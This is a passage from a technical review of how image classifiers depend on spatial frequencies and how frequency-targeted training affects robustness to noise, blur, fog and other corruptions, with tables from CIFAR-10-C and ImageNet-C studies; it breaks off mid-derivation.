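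A low-pass filter removes all frequencies above a cut-off, so it cannot show which part of the removed range mattered. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead removed one ring of frequencies at a time. They chose ring widths that gave each ring an equal share of what they call energy, with five rings for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and ten for two sets of larger pictures (ImageNet animals and faces). They tested three families of networks on each dataset.

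The results depended mostly on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the third and fourth of the five rings mattered most, and on SVHN, the second and third. On the animals and faces, the lower rings tended to matter more. The network's design changed the size of the losses but not their pattern, and depth again had almost no effect. Abello and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against a high-frequency bias, and suggested that "mid-frequency" would be a better name for what they saw.

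They also divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared change the filter made to the pixels. By this measure, the middle and high rings ranked highest on every dataset. They define energy as the sum of the waves' magnitudes, without squaring them, so the higher rings have less power in the usual sense and removing them changes the pixels less. If the rings had equal power, every filter would have changed the pixels by the same amount and the two rankings would have agreed.

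*Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) concludes that convolutional networks prefer low and middle frequencies and make much less use of high ones. This can be consistent with findings that networks rely on high frequencies, because low frequencies hold most of a photograph's energy. A network can depend on low frequencies more in total and still depend on high frequencies more than their small energy would suggest. The paper links the preference to two properties of the dataset. How energy is spread across frequencies mainly affects which frequencies a network learns first, and how consistent a frequency band is within each class mainly affects how well the network can use it to tell classes apart.

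### Adding one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues use Fourier heat maps to test a classifier's sensitivity to each frequency, rather than its reliance on it, which filtering tests. They add one wave at a time to the test images, scaled to a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet. In each colour channel they choose at random whether to flip the wave's light and dark, so the stripes are often coloured. Each point on the map is the error for one wave, measured over 1,000 random test images for CIFAR-10 or the entire validation set for ImageNet.

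A CIFAR-10 map has 1,024 points but only 514 different waves, because most waves appear twice. On ImageNet, the norm of 15.7 changes a typical pixel by about 7% of the brightness range, roughly half the relative change on CIFAR-10. A single CIFAR-10 test wave has more energy, all at one frequency, than the whole pattern of Gaussian noise at CIFAR-10-C's highest severity, which has a norm of about 3.2 in each channel.

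Yin and colleagues found that the clean-trained CIFAR-10 network made many errors at every frequency except the lowest, and they found the same pattern on ImageNet. Adding some waves of norm 15.7 to ImageNet pictures reduced accuracy to below 30%. Some waves of norm 24 reduced it to below 10%, although a person could still see what was in the picture. When the researchers instead added random noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the clean-trained CIFAR-10 network had less than half the error of networks trained on noisy or adversarial images.

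Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged the same kind of test over all frequencies. At norm 4, their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 31.5%, while their SVHN network's fell only from 96.4% to 77.4%. The CIFAR-10 network made the most errors at medium and high frequencies, and the SVHN network at low and medium ones. So "all but the lowest frequencies" fairly describes CIFAR-10 networks, but not clean-trained networks in general.

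Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, independently made similar maps, starting from a theoretical argument. A convolution, like a uniform blur, multiplies a wave by a factor and leaves its frequency unchanged. In a network made only of convolutions, the factors of successive layers combine, and the input pattern that the network amplifies most is a single wave in some mixture of colours. Layers that skip pixels mix a few waves. The proof assumes that the image wraps round at its edges and that the network has no non-linear steps. Real networks have many such steps, so the theory gives a reason to test waves but does not predict the outcome.

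They measured the share of images for which the wave changed the network's answer, whether or not that answer had been right. On CIFAR-10 they limited the change in any pixel to 10/255 of the brightness range, less than a quarter of the peak change in Yin and colleagues' test. The most damaging wave for each network changed between 51% and 82% of its answers, while random noise within the same limit changed 5% to 8%. On ImageNet, where the limit was 20/255, a single wave used for all four networks changed 62% to 76% of answers, while noise changed 15% to 20%.

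Tsuzuku and Sato also tested a network without convolutions, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. In most cases it had no such weak spots. This supports the idea that convolution itself makes single waves so damaging, though the two kinds of network also differ in other ways. In the convolutional networks, neighbouring frequencies tended to be about equally damaging. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest this is because a convolution's grid of weights is usually tiny compared with the image, and a small grid cannot distinguish well between similar frequencies.

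On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato's networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly robust at high ones. Most of the high frequencies they found harmless lie outside Yin and colleagues' main ImageNet map, which shows only waves up to 31 cycles in each direction, out of a possible 112, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to. The maps are also easy to misread when compared, because one group puts low frequencies in the centre and the other puts high frequencies there.

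### Measuring sensitivity from the gradient

A heat map needs hundreds of passes through the test set, and its result depends on the size of the wave. Krishnamachari and colleagues replaced it with a calculation. During training, a network has a loss, a number that is large when it gives the correct answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, says how fast the loss rises when each pixel changes slightly. With a suitably scaled Fourier transform, transforming this gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with the strength of each wave. The sensitivity at frequency $k$ is that frequency's share of the total:

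$$S_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}\big|\mathcal{F}(\nabla_x L)[u,v]\big|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}\big|\mathcal{F}(\nabla_x L)[u,v]\big|^2}$$

Here $r(u,v)$ is the distance from the centre of the spectrum, rounded to a whole number. The sum leaves out the average brightness. The published curves are averages over 1,000 validation images.

The first toy classifier in this report computes $a+10b$, so its gradient is ten times larger for the fine wave than for the coarse one. Its shares are therefore about 1% low and 99% high, although its reliance on the fine wave is zero.

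Clean-trained networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies on ImageNet, high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and low frequencies on SVHN. Their sensitivity curves varied little between images. Architecture also mattered among the ImageNet networks. InceptionV3 leaned towards low frequencies, while a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and has no stack of convolutions, was sensitive to middle and high ones. Because the measure is differentiable, researchers can add it to the loss to train a network towards a chosen frequency bias, which they cannot do with a heat map.

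Each $S_k$ is a sum over a ring, and rings further out contain more waves. A network equally sensitive to every wave would therefore have a curve that rises steadily up to half the image width, so the CIFAR-10 peak at high frequencies overstates the sensitivity to each wave there. This effect can't explain the SVHN peak, which is at low frequencies, where the rings contain fewer waves. The shares also add up to 1, so two networks can have identical curves even if one is ten times as fragile as the other. Finally, a gradient is accurate only for very small changes, and the noise in CIFAR-10-C is well beyond that range.

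### Why the probes can disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from filtered images being unfamiliar, and Jo and Bengio's results give a rough estimate of how much. Their 200-layer network trained on ordinary images had an error of 5.2% on ordinary images and 23.4% on low-pass images, while the same design trained on low-pass images had an error of 7.1% on them. The missing information therefore accounts for about 2 of the 18 extra percentage points, and the other 16 come from how the ordinary network handles images unlike those it trained on. When Jo and Bengio trained one network on ordinary, low-pass and randomly filtered images together, its errors on the three kinds were 5.4%, 7.3% and 6.3%. So the heavy reliance on fine detail comes largely from the training images rather than the network's design.

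Jo and Bengio also tested random filtering. They deleted a random tenth of the frequency components, using a pattern that differed between colour channels but was the same for every image. The network trained on low-pass images misclassified 17.1% of these pictures, compared with 6.4% of unfiltered ones. It had learned to classify images without fine detail, and the filter preserved most of the coarse information, but the filter also introduced colour distortions and other artefacts that were absent from the training images.

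The heat map has the opposite problem, since its waves have the same size at every frequency, while the waves in photographs get weaker as frequency rises. In the 32-pixel image with an exact inverse-square spectrum from the last section, the added wave of norm 4 is about 1.6 times as strong as the image's own wave at 1 cycle, 13 times as strong at 8 cycles and 24 times as strong at 15 cycles. The inputs near the edge of the map are therefore much less like photographs than those near the centre. Some of the fragility away from the centre must come from using the same norm at every frequency.

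Perturbing images with waves of equal size at every frequency is the right test for pixel noise, which has a flat spectrum, but a poor guide to robustness against fog, which adds mostly low-frequency haze.

Finally, "high" means different things on different datasets. The edge of a CIFAR-10 spectrum is at 16 cycles per image, about a seventh of the way to the edge of an ImageNet spectrum. A network that relied on details of the same size relative to the object would count as high-frequency on CIFAR-10 and low-to-middle-frequency on ImageNet. This may explain part of the difference between the two datasets in the gradient measure and the ring experiments. It can't explain why SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 on every probe, since their images are the same size.

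### Different frequencies for different classes

All the probes so far average over a whole dataset. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (*What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, 2023) looked at individual classes and found that a network can depend on a small, specific set of frequencies for one class but not for another. They call such a set a frequency shortcut.

The first experiments used artificial images. There were four datasets, each with four classes built from random waves. In each dataset, one class used a single frequency band, which ranged from the lowest band in the first dataset to the highest in the fourth. The network always learned that class first, even when its band was the highest. Earlier work on regression, where a network fits a curve instead of choosing a label, had found that networks learn low frequencies first. In classification, at least on these datasets,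 the network first learned whichever frequencies made a class easiest to distinguish from the others.

The same thing happened with a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A ResNet-18 learned the zebra and hummingbird classes fastest. Zebra pictures have unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird pictures have unusually low energy at almost all frequencies.

To find the shortcuts, Wang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and measured how much the loss rose. They then kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most and deleted all others from every test image. If the network still recognises zebras in these filtered images, the 5% selected for zebras are enough to identify them. If it also labels other things as zebras, those frequencies lead the network to answer "zebra" regardless of what the image shows.

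| Network | Class whose frequencies remain | Images of that class still recognised | Other images given that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | zebra | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | container ship | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 | airliner | 8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | zebra | 16% | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | airliner | 54% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | container ship | 70% | 23% |
| VGG16 | container ship | 70% | 42% |

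The larger ResNet-50 lost most of the zebra shortcut but gained one for airliners. A vision transformer was tested with frequencies that Wang and colleagues had selected for a different network, one trained on pictures with altered textures. The transformer recognised 92% of container ships but also labelled 25% of the other images as container ships. Training on altered textures had given the other network a strong shortcut for Siamese cats, based more on shape. The transformer showed this shortcut too, recognising 82% of Siamese cats and labelling 22% of the other images as Siamese cats.

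A picture stripped of 95% of its frequencies is very unlike the training images, though, and the network still has to assign it a class. If it tends to label any smeared picture "container ship", the last column would be high even if the network had learned no shortcut. With only 50 test images per class, small differences in the table also mean little.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether shortcuts affect new data, using art, toys, sketches and other depictions of related classes. They used horses in place of zebras to test whether the networks had learned the animal's shape or only its stripes. The ResNet-18 classified 2 of the 70 horses as zebras. This low rate fits a stripe shortcut, but it is weak evidence because a network that recognized zebras correctly should also not classify horses as zebras.

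They also report that classes whose shortcut features are still present score above average on the new data, which gives a false impression of robustness. Their figures support this for fishing vessels, which replaced container ships. The ResNet-18 classified 43% of them correctly, against an average of 37%. But the tabby cats that replaced Siamese cats scored only 27%, and five of the six networks did worse on them than on average.

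Even so, the class-by-class results make it hard to summarize which frequencies a network uses. Removing fine detail could make a network misclassify most zebras but few trucks, and the average drop in accuracy would then suggest a moderate reliance on fine detail that is true of neither class. Shortcuts can also lie at low frequencies, as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* argues for images in which texture identifies the class.

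### From the probes to corruption failures

On CIFAR-10-C, a clean-trained network's accuracy roughly follows the order that the heat map suggests. Yin and colleagues measured average accuracies of 64% on the three noise corruptions, 77% on the blurs and most digital corruptions, and 88% on brightness, fog, snow and contrast. This order does not hold on ImageNet. Their network scored 44.9% on Gaussian noise, a high-frequency corruption, and 44.5% on contrast, a low-frequency one. Its worst result was 36.6% on zoom blur.

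Neither result is strong evidence about the cause, because the corruptions are not matched for severity and their settings differ between the two benchmarks. A change in the order of the corruptions may reflect the benchmark as much as the network.

The probes are more informative about some corruptions than others. Blur closely resembles a low-pass filter. The strongest Gaussian blur in CIFAR-10-C leaves 39% of a wave's amplitude at 7 cycles and 10% at 11, so a network that fails on low-pass filtered images with a cutoff between those frequencies will probably fail on the blurred ones. For noise, the heat map tests the right kind of disturbance but only one frequency at a time, while noise combines hundreds of faint waves whose effects may not add up.

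Performance on fog and contrast is harder to predict from either test, because both corruptions also weaken the whole spectrum, which none of these experiments did. A clean-trained network's tolerance of low-frequency waves may explain why it copes with the haze in fog, but we can't infer from it how well the network copes with the loss of contrast.

Even better probes of the same kind could not show whether a network fails on noise because it is sensitive to high frequencies. The network may be fragile in general, which would explain both the sensitivity and the failures, and then shifting its frequency bias would not help. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters have to change the bias deliberately and see which corruption errors change with it.

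## Experiments that force a classifier towards low or high frequencies

The most direct way to change which frequencies a network uses is to filter every image before it enters the network, in both training and testing. Yin and colleagues did this by placing a fixed filter, called a front end, before an otherwise ordinary network. They did not train any of these networks on corrupted images, so any change in robustness comes from the filter.

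On CIFAR-10, the low-pass front end keeps a square of 15 by 15 points out of 32 by 32, or waves of up to 7 cycles in each direction. On ImageNet, it keeps 45 by 45 out of 224 by 224, or up to 22 cycles. The high-pass front ends have bandwidths of 31 on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

| Test images | No filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
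|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10**, clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 91.6 | 62.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 86.9 | 79.3 |
| **ImageNet**, clean | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
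| Glass blur | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

Low-pass filtering helps with noise and blur and hurts with fog and contrast, which broadly fits the frequency explanation. But a simple version of that explanation would not predict the sizes of these effects.

### Why low-pass filtering helps blur more than noise

The CIFAR-10 filter discards 78% of the points in the spectrum, and therefore 78% of the energy of flat-spectrum noise. But accuracy on shot noise rises by only 7 points, compared with 17 on Gaussian blur.

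Blur is the easier case because it does nearly the same thing as the filter. A network trained with the filter in place never receives the finest detail, so it does not depend on that detail when blur removes it. The gains are even larger for glass blur and pixelation, at 31 and 18 points. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels and pixelation replaces small blocks with their averages. Both leave local averages almost unchanged, so most of the damage is at frequencies the filter removes.

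The filter does not weaken noise in the band it keeps, and this remaining noise still lowers accuracy. Under shot noise, the unfiltered CIFAR-10 network falls 28.5 points below its own clean accuracy and the low-pass network falls 17.9 points below its own, so removing 78% of the noise energy prevents only about 37% of the loss. On ImageNet, the filter removes 96% of the noise energy, and the loss from Gaussian noise shrinks from 31 points to 22.

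The ImageNet result is especially striking because the low-pass network misclassifies about half of the noisy images even though the noise left after filtering is fairly weak. In the idealised 224-pixel photograph used earlier, even the strongest ImageNet-C noise is weaker than the image below about 26 cycles, which covers nearly all of the band that the filter keeps. The network must therefore be quite sensitive to small disturbances within that band, although this is inferred from the accuracies, since Yin and colleagues give no Fourier heat maps for the filtered networks. Nothing in its training discouraged this sensitivity, because it was trained only on clean, filtered images.

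Noise augmentation is a useful comparison because it removes no frequencies. A network trained with it has almost the same average accuracy over the fifteen CIFAR-10 corruptions as the low-pass network (83.0%), but the low-pass network is much better on Gaussian blur and much worse on noise. Calling both networks "low-frequency" hides most of the difference between them.

### Snow and contrast do not behave as expected

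A low-pass front end raises accuracy on snow from 85.1% to 86.9%, even though it lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. This is unexpected because snow counts as a low-frequency corruption by its average spectrum, so a low-pass front end should reduce accuracy on it. The gap between clean and snow accuracy shrinks from 11.2 points to 5.5 with the low-pass front end and grows to 14.5 with the high-pass one.

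This is probably because snow's thin streaks add fine detail that the filter removes, while the whitening that dominates snow's spectrum does relatively little harm at CIFAR-10-C's mild settings. The gain is small, and Yin and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. They also couldn't test snow on ImageNet because of a software problem, so the table alone is limited evidence, though later experiments with other methods had similar results.

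In the earlier two-band example, reducing contrast alone harmed both classifiers equally, but the real low-pass network loses 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet when contrast is reduced. Thresholds inside the network could be responsible, although the unfiltered network has them too, and it is not clear why filtering would make them matter more.

On CIFAR-10, low-pass filtering reduces the network's accuracy more on the contrast corruption, which adds no haze, than on fog. Some of the network's weakness in fog may therefore be unrelated to the haze's spectrum, although the usual account of fog emphasises the haze.

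### A high-pass filter that removes one row and one column

A high-pass filter of bandwidth 31 removes only 63 of the 1,024 points in a 32-by-32 spectrum. It keeps a 31-by-31 square, which leaves out only the row and column where the frequency in one direction is zero. The filter therefore discards the average brightness and any wave that varies only across the image or only down it. It keeps the wave with one cycle across and one cycle down, which is one of the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, the equivalent filter discards 447 of 50,176 points, less than 1%.

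These few points include some of the strongest waves in a photograph. If the spectrum follows the inverse-square law exactly, they hold about 31% of a CIFAR-10 image's energy and 20% of an ImageNet image's, not counting the average brightness. They hold only 6% and 1% of the energy of flat noise. The filter therefore weakens the photograph much more than the noise, which helps explain why the high-pass network scores 14 points lower on shot noise.

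With fog, however, the filter removes a larger share of the haze than of the photograph. If the roughest ImageNet-C haze is equally strong in all directions, the filter removes about 70% of its energy, and it removes more from smoother haze. It also removes any uniform brightening. After filtering, the photograph is nearly three times as strong relative to the haze as it was before.

With a high-pass front end, accuracy on ImageNet rises from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, while accuracy on clean images falls by 1.2 points. These two gains are exceptions to Yin and colleagues' statement that such a filter degrades performance on all corruptions, which is true of their CIFAR-10 results. The worse result on CIFAR-10 fog is not surprising, because that fog is much milder and lowers the unfiltered network's accuracy by only 6 points.

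*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* reports a similar effect on images whose classes depend on texture. Fog at the lowest ImageNet-C severity reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy by as much as 70% on some of these tasks, and removing low-frequency components improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. The paper's explanation is that the networks had learned low-frequency shortcuts, which fog disrupts.

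A training schedule can push a network the same way without any filter at test time. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), a model trains first on low-frequency versions of images and later on full ones. One might expect this to produce a low-frequency network, but the finished model was more robust than its baseline to brightness, contrast, fog and frost, and less robust to noise. The paper interprets this as a high-frequency bias acquired in the later stage. (It groups snow with the blurs, as a mid-frequency corruption.)

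### Changing the spectrum of the gradient

*How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* uses Jacobian frequency regularisation to change how a network responds to images, without filtering the images. The Jacobian here is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, the same quantity Krishnamachari and colleagues used to measure sensitivity.

At each training step, the method computes this gradient, takes its Fourier transform and averages the magnitudes over the three colour channels. It then reduces the result to a single number. For one row of the spectrum, with magnitudes $M_1$ to $M_l$ ordered from the lowest frequency to the highest, the number is

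$$B=\prod_{i=1}^{l}M_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where the exponents $\alpha_i$ fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. Large low-frequency magnitudes increase $B$ and large high-frequency magnitudes reduce it. With three frequencies the exponents are 1, 0 and −1, so $B=M_1/M_3$. Doubling the whole gradient leaves $B$ unchanged because the exponents add up to zero. The full bias term, $B_{\text{low}}$, is the sum of these products over all rows and columns.

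The training loss then becomes

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}-\lambda_{\text{freq}}\log B_{\text{low}},$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. A positive $\lambda_{\text{freq}}$ pushes the gradient towards low frequencies, and a negative one towards high frequencies. The price is a second pass of differentiation, which makes each training step nearly four times as slow on TinyImageNet. The paper describes the result as a change in which features the network relies on. Strictly, the penalty acts on the distribution of *sensitivity*, and only for very small disturbances.

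On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 had a bias term of 1.56. The penalty raised it to 16.71, while clean accuracy stayed at 93.1%. Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 54.3% on Gaussian noise and from 59.6% to 64.3% on shot noise. Accuracy on Gaussian, defocus, zoom and motion blur hardly changed, with differences smaller than the variation between training runs. The low-pass front end had nearly the opposite effect. A plausible explanation is that the penalty made the network less sensitive to fine-grained disturbances but left it reliant on fine detail, which blur removes.

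There was little sign of a trade-off. Accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.5% on contrast, but it rose from 86.2% to 86.6% on fog, by 1.5 points on snow and by 3.6 points on frost. On CIFAR-100-C, the penalised network was more accurate on 17 of 19 corruptions, including fog, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.0%.

The trade-off appears when the penalty is added to adversarial training. The networks in the next table were all trained against FGSM, an attack that changes each image in a single step. They differ only in the direction of the penalty, except that the low-frequency network also had a slightly higher peak learning rate.

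| CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | Towards high frequencies | No penalty | Towards low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 67.2 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| Contrast | 50.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Brightness | 81.0 | 83.0 | 77.0 |
| Snow | 75.1 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 70.6 | 68.5 | 74.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.6 |

Accuracy on fog, contrast and noise changes in the expected directions. Accuracy on brightness and snow falls whether the penalty favors low or high frequencies, and accuracy on Gaussian blur rises in both cases. The differences between the first two columns are uncertain, because those networks' accuracy on noise varied by 5 to 7 points between runs.

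A bigger problem is that, besides shifting the frequency preference, the penalty made the adversarial training work. Without it, the FGSM-trained network classified 85% of single-step adversarial images correctly but only 0.01% of images attacked with PGD, a stronger attack that takes many steps. Adding the low-frequency penalty raised accuracy against PGD to 46%. The last two columns therefore compare a failed adversarial training run with a successful one, and that difference alone could change how a network handles fog and noise.

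The bias terms support this suspicion.

| Network | $B_{\text{low}}$ | Gaussian noise (%) | Fog (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.56 | 48.7 | 86.2 |
| Ordinary training with penalty | 16.71 | 54.3 | 86.6 |
| FGSM training with penalty | 15.41 | 76.6 | 56.6 |
| PGD training, no penalty | 7.49 | 75.2 | 56.4 |

In this comparison, adversarial training predicts the corruption results, but $B_{\text{low}}$ does not. The two adversarially trained networks have nearly identical accuracies although one has twice the bias term of the other, and the two networks with the highest bias terms differ by 30 points on fog.

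The paper's partial answer is that adversarial training concentrates the gradient at the very lowest frequencies, while the penalty alone does not. Stronger penalties did concentrate it there, but overall performance got worse. This explanation may well be right, but it means one number cannot summarise a network's frequency bias well enough to predict its performance in fog.

### Pairing a low-frequency and a high-frequency expert

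If pushing a network towards low or high frequencies helps with some corruptions and hurts with others, two networks pushed in opposite directions might compensate for each other's weaknesses. Saikia and colleagues built such a pair, called RoHL, and averaged the two networks' predicted probabilities. Their "high-frequency expert" is the network that withstands high-frequency corruptions, probably by depending less on high frequencies, so the name is easy to misread.

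Part of its training is a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values in a grid:

$$L_{\text{TV}}=\sum_{i,j}\lvert x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}\rvert+\lvert x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}\rvert$$

Here $x$ is the output of one pattern detector in the network's first layer. Noise makes these outputs vary sharply from point to point, and the penalty favours detectors whose outputs are smooth. This expert is then trained briefly on images with Gaussian noise and blur, while the low-frequency expert is trained further on images with altered contrast. Both experts also use AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that train on a wide mix of altered images.

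The penalty on its own is this work's cleanest test of the frequency explanation because it involves no noisy or blurred images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding it to AugMix reduced the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%. Error fell on corruptions that affect high frequencies but rose on brightness, contrast and fog. Error on clean images also rose, from 11.8% to 14.8%. The penalty helped most on the first layer and less when Saikia and colleagues applied it deeper in the network.

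Averaging any two networks tends to reduce error, so the fairest baseline on the full ImageNet-C is a pair of networks both trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. The scores below are errors relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Pair trained alike | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 43 | 36 |
| Shot noise | 82 | 42 | 35 |
| Impulse noise | 83 | 42 | 34 |
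| Defocus blur | 75 | 48 | 45 |
| Glass blur | 89 | 63 | 55 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 49 | 56 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 61 | 66 |
| Snow | 78 | 57 | 57 |
| Frost | 75 | 55 | 50 |
| Fog | 66 | 53 | 53 |
| Brightness | 57 | 50 | 47 |
| Contrast | 71 | 46 | 35 |
| Elastic distortion | 85 | 68 | 64 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 42 | 36 |
| JPEG compression | 77 | 59 | 50 |
| **Mean (mCE)** | 76.7 | 51.9 | 47.9 |

The experts also have the lowest clean error, 22.7% against 24.0% for the pair trained alike. The largest gain is on contrast, which the low-frequency expert was trained on, followed by JPEG compression, glass blur and the three kinds of noise. Because the training corruptions, Gaussian noise and contrast, are also in the test, these gains are weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. Performance did not improve on fog and snow, and it got worse on motion and zoom blur. The extra training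 probably caused the decline, because a version of the pair without it scored 47 on motion blur and 58 on zoom blur.

Dividing the frequencies between two networks also seems to help less than the total-variation penalty does. On the 100-class subset, Saikia and colleagues trained two networks, each on noise, blur and contrast, and the pair had an average corruption error of 29.0%. Training one network on noise and blur and the other on contrast reduced the error only to 28.4%. Adding the total-variation penalty reduced it further to 25.9%.

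Results on real weather were somewhat better than expected from the synthetic scores. On objects cropped from DAWN, a set of 1,000 traffic photographs taken in bad weather, the two experts had error rates of 17.7% in fog and 10.6% in snow, compared with 19.0% and 13.5% for the pair trained alike.

### Networks trained to resemble mouse and monkey vision

Several groups have made networks more robust by training them to resemble animal brains, without targeting any particular frequency. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) asked whether a shift towards low frequencies explains the improvement.

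They examined two such networks. The first was trained with an extra loss term that encouraged it to represent two images similarly whenever neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex (V1) had responded similarly to them. The second was trained both to classify images and to predict the responses of monkey V1 neurons. Both networks used greyscale images, from CIFAR-10 for the mouse version and TinyImageNet for the monkey version. Both were more accurate than their baselines on corrupted images, with the largest gains on noise, and slightly less accurate on clean images.

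To measure whether a network relies more on low or high frequencies, Li and colleagues made hybrid images. They combined the frequencies below a cutoff from a picture of one class with the frequencies above it from a picture of another, and recorded which class the network predicted. As the cutoff rises, more of the hybrid comes from the low-frequency picture, and at some cutoff the network becomes equally likely to predict either class. The lower this cutoff is, the more weight the network gives to low frequencies.

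| Network | Switching point (share of the maximum frequency) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 baseline | 0.528 |
| Mouse-trained | 0.371 |
| TinyImageNet baseline | 0.426 |
| Monkey-trained | 0.376 |

On a CIFAR-10 image, the mouse-trained network switches at about 6 cycles and its baseline at about 8.4. The test measures which frequency band determines the classification when two bands contain evidence for different classes, which is slightly different from reliance or sensitivity. It is also weaker near the switching point, where the CIFAR-10 baseline chose neither of the two classes about half the time.

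The difference between the animals fits the frequencies their V1 neurons prefer. Mouse neurons prefer about 2.7 cycles per image at the size at which the mice viewed the pictures, while monkey neurons prefer about 16.3. But the monkey-trained network became more robust with only a small shift in frequency preference, so something else must contribute. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 encodes other robust features, and they cite earlier evidence that the monkey-trained network concentrates on the important regions of an image.

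They also tested the frequency explanation directly by putting a fixed Gaussian blur in front of an ordinary network. Moderate blur improved average accuracy on corrupted images for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but too much blur reduced it. At each frequency, the blur weakens image and noise equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. Later layers could in principle amplify the weakened frequencies again, so the benefit must come partly from the network not learning to do this.

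*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) challenges the idea that frequency explains the advantages of brain-guided networks. The study trained networks with four kinds of filtering, including a low-pass filter at 3.5 cycles per image and a Gaussian blur 1.5 pixels wide, the width Li and colleagues used for their main CIFAR-10 blur network. The filtering did not produce clean preferences for particular frequencies, and none of the networks became more robust to adversarial attack. This is a serious objection to the idea that frequency fully explains adversarial robustness, but it is less relevant to noise and fog, which these tests did not include.

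### When a low-frequency push does not help with noise

Pushing a classifier towards low frequencies can achieve little, as *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows. The method modifies the first three convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. During training, each of these layers processes its input twice, once unchanged and once after a low-pass filter, and an extra loss term penalises the squared difference between the two outputs. This is meant to make the early layers ignore whatever the filter removes.

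Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose only from 68.33% to 68.60%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 84.2%. Accuracy on some individual corruptions changed more.

| CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | Baseline | Low-frequency method |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, average of four types | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| Impulse noise | 53.4 | 45.9 |
| Blur, average of five types | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Fog | 70.8 | 68.8 |
| Contrast | 53.8 | 52.6 |
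| Frost | 71.5 | 74.6 |
| Snow | 74.1 | 75.2 |

Almost all of the drop in accuracy on noise comes from impulse noise, since the other three types changed by 0.3 points or less. Ranabhat and colleagues suggest that the method suppresses fine detail that would have helped to distinguish classes in noisy images. That probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because Yin and colleagues' low-pass front end removed such detail completely and still gained 6 points on impulse noise. The extra loss term may also have barely changed the network's frequency bias. A layer can reduce the squared difference just by shrinking all its outputs, and later layers can scale them back up. The paper doesn't measure frequency bias, so we can't tell whether this happened. Its baseline is also weak, scoring 8 points lower on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-18 in the gradient-penalty experiments.

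*Frequency Regularization* (2025) found a similar split with a much more common technique, L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The penalty shifted networks towards low frequencies and made them more accurate on low-resolution images, but their accuracy fell faster than the baseline's under Gaussian noise. The paper suggests that the regularised network has fewer redundant features to rely on when noise disturbs the low frequencies as well.

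Ranabhat and colleagues' method improved robustness to snow and frost but reduced robustness to fog and contrast changes. The low-pass front end produced the same split between snow and fog, and the gradient penalty on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network also helped more with snow and frost than with fog. Each result is small and could have its own explanation, but under all three methods snow responded differently from fog, even though both are labelled "low-frequency".

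## Training on noisy, adversarial or varied images

Unlike a front end, which changes every image that reaches the network, augmentation changes only the training images. The network still receives every frequency at test time, and training alone determines how much weight it gives each one.

### Why training on noise makes fine detail expensive

A linear classifier shows the effect exactly. Suppose it multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and trains to bring the total close to a target $y$, say +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Adding independent noise $n$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel changes the expected squared error to

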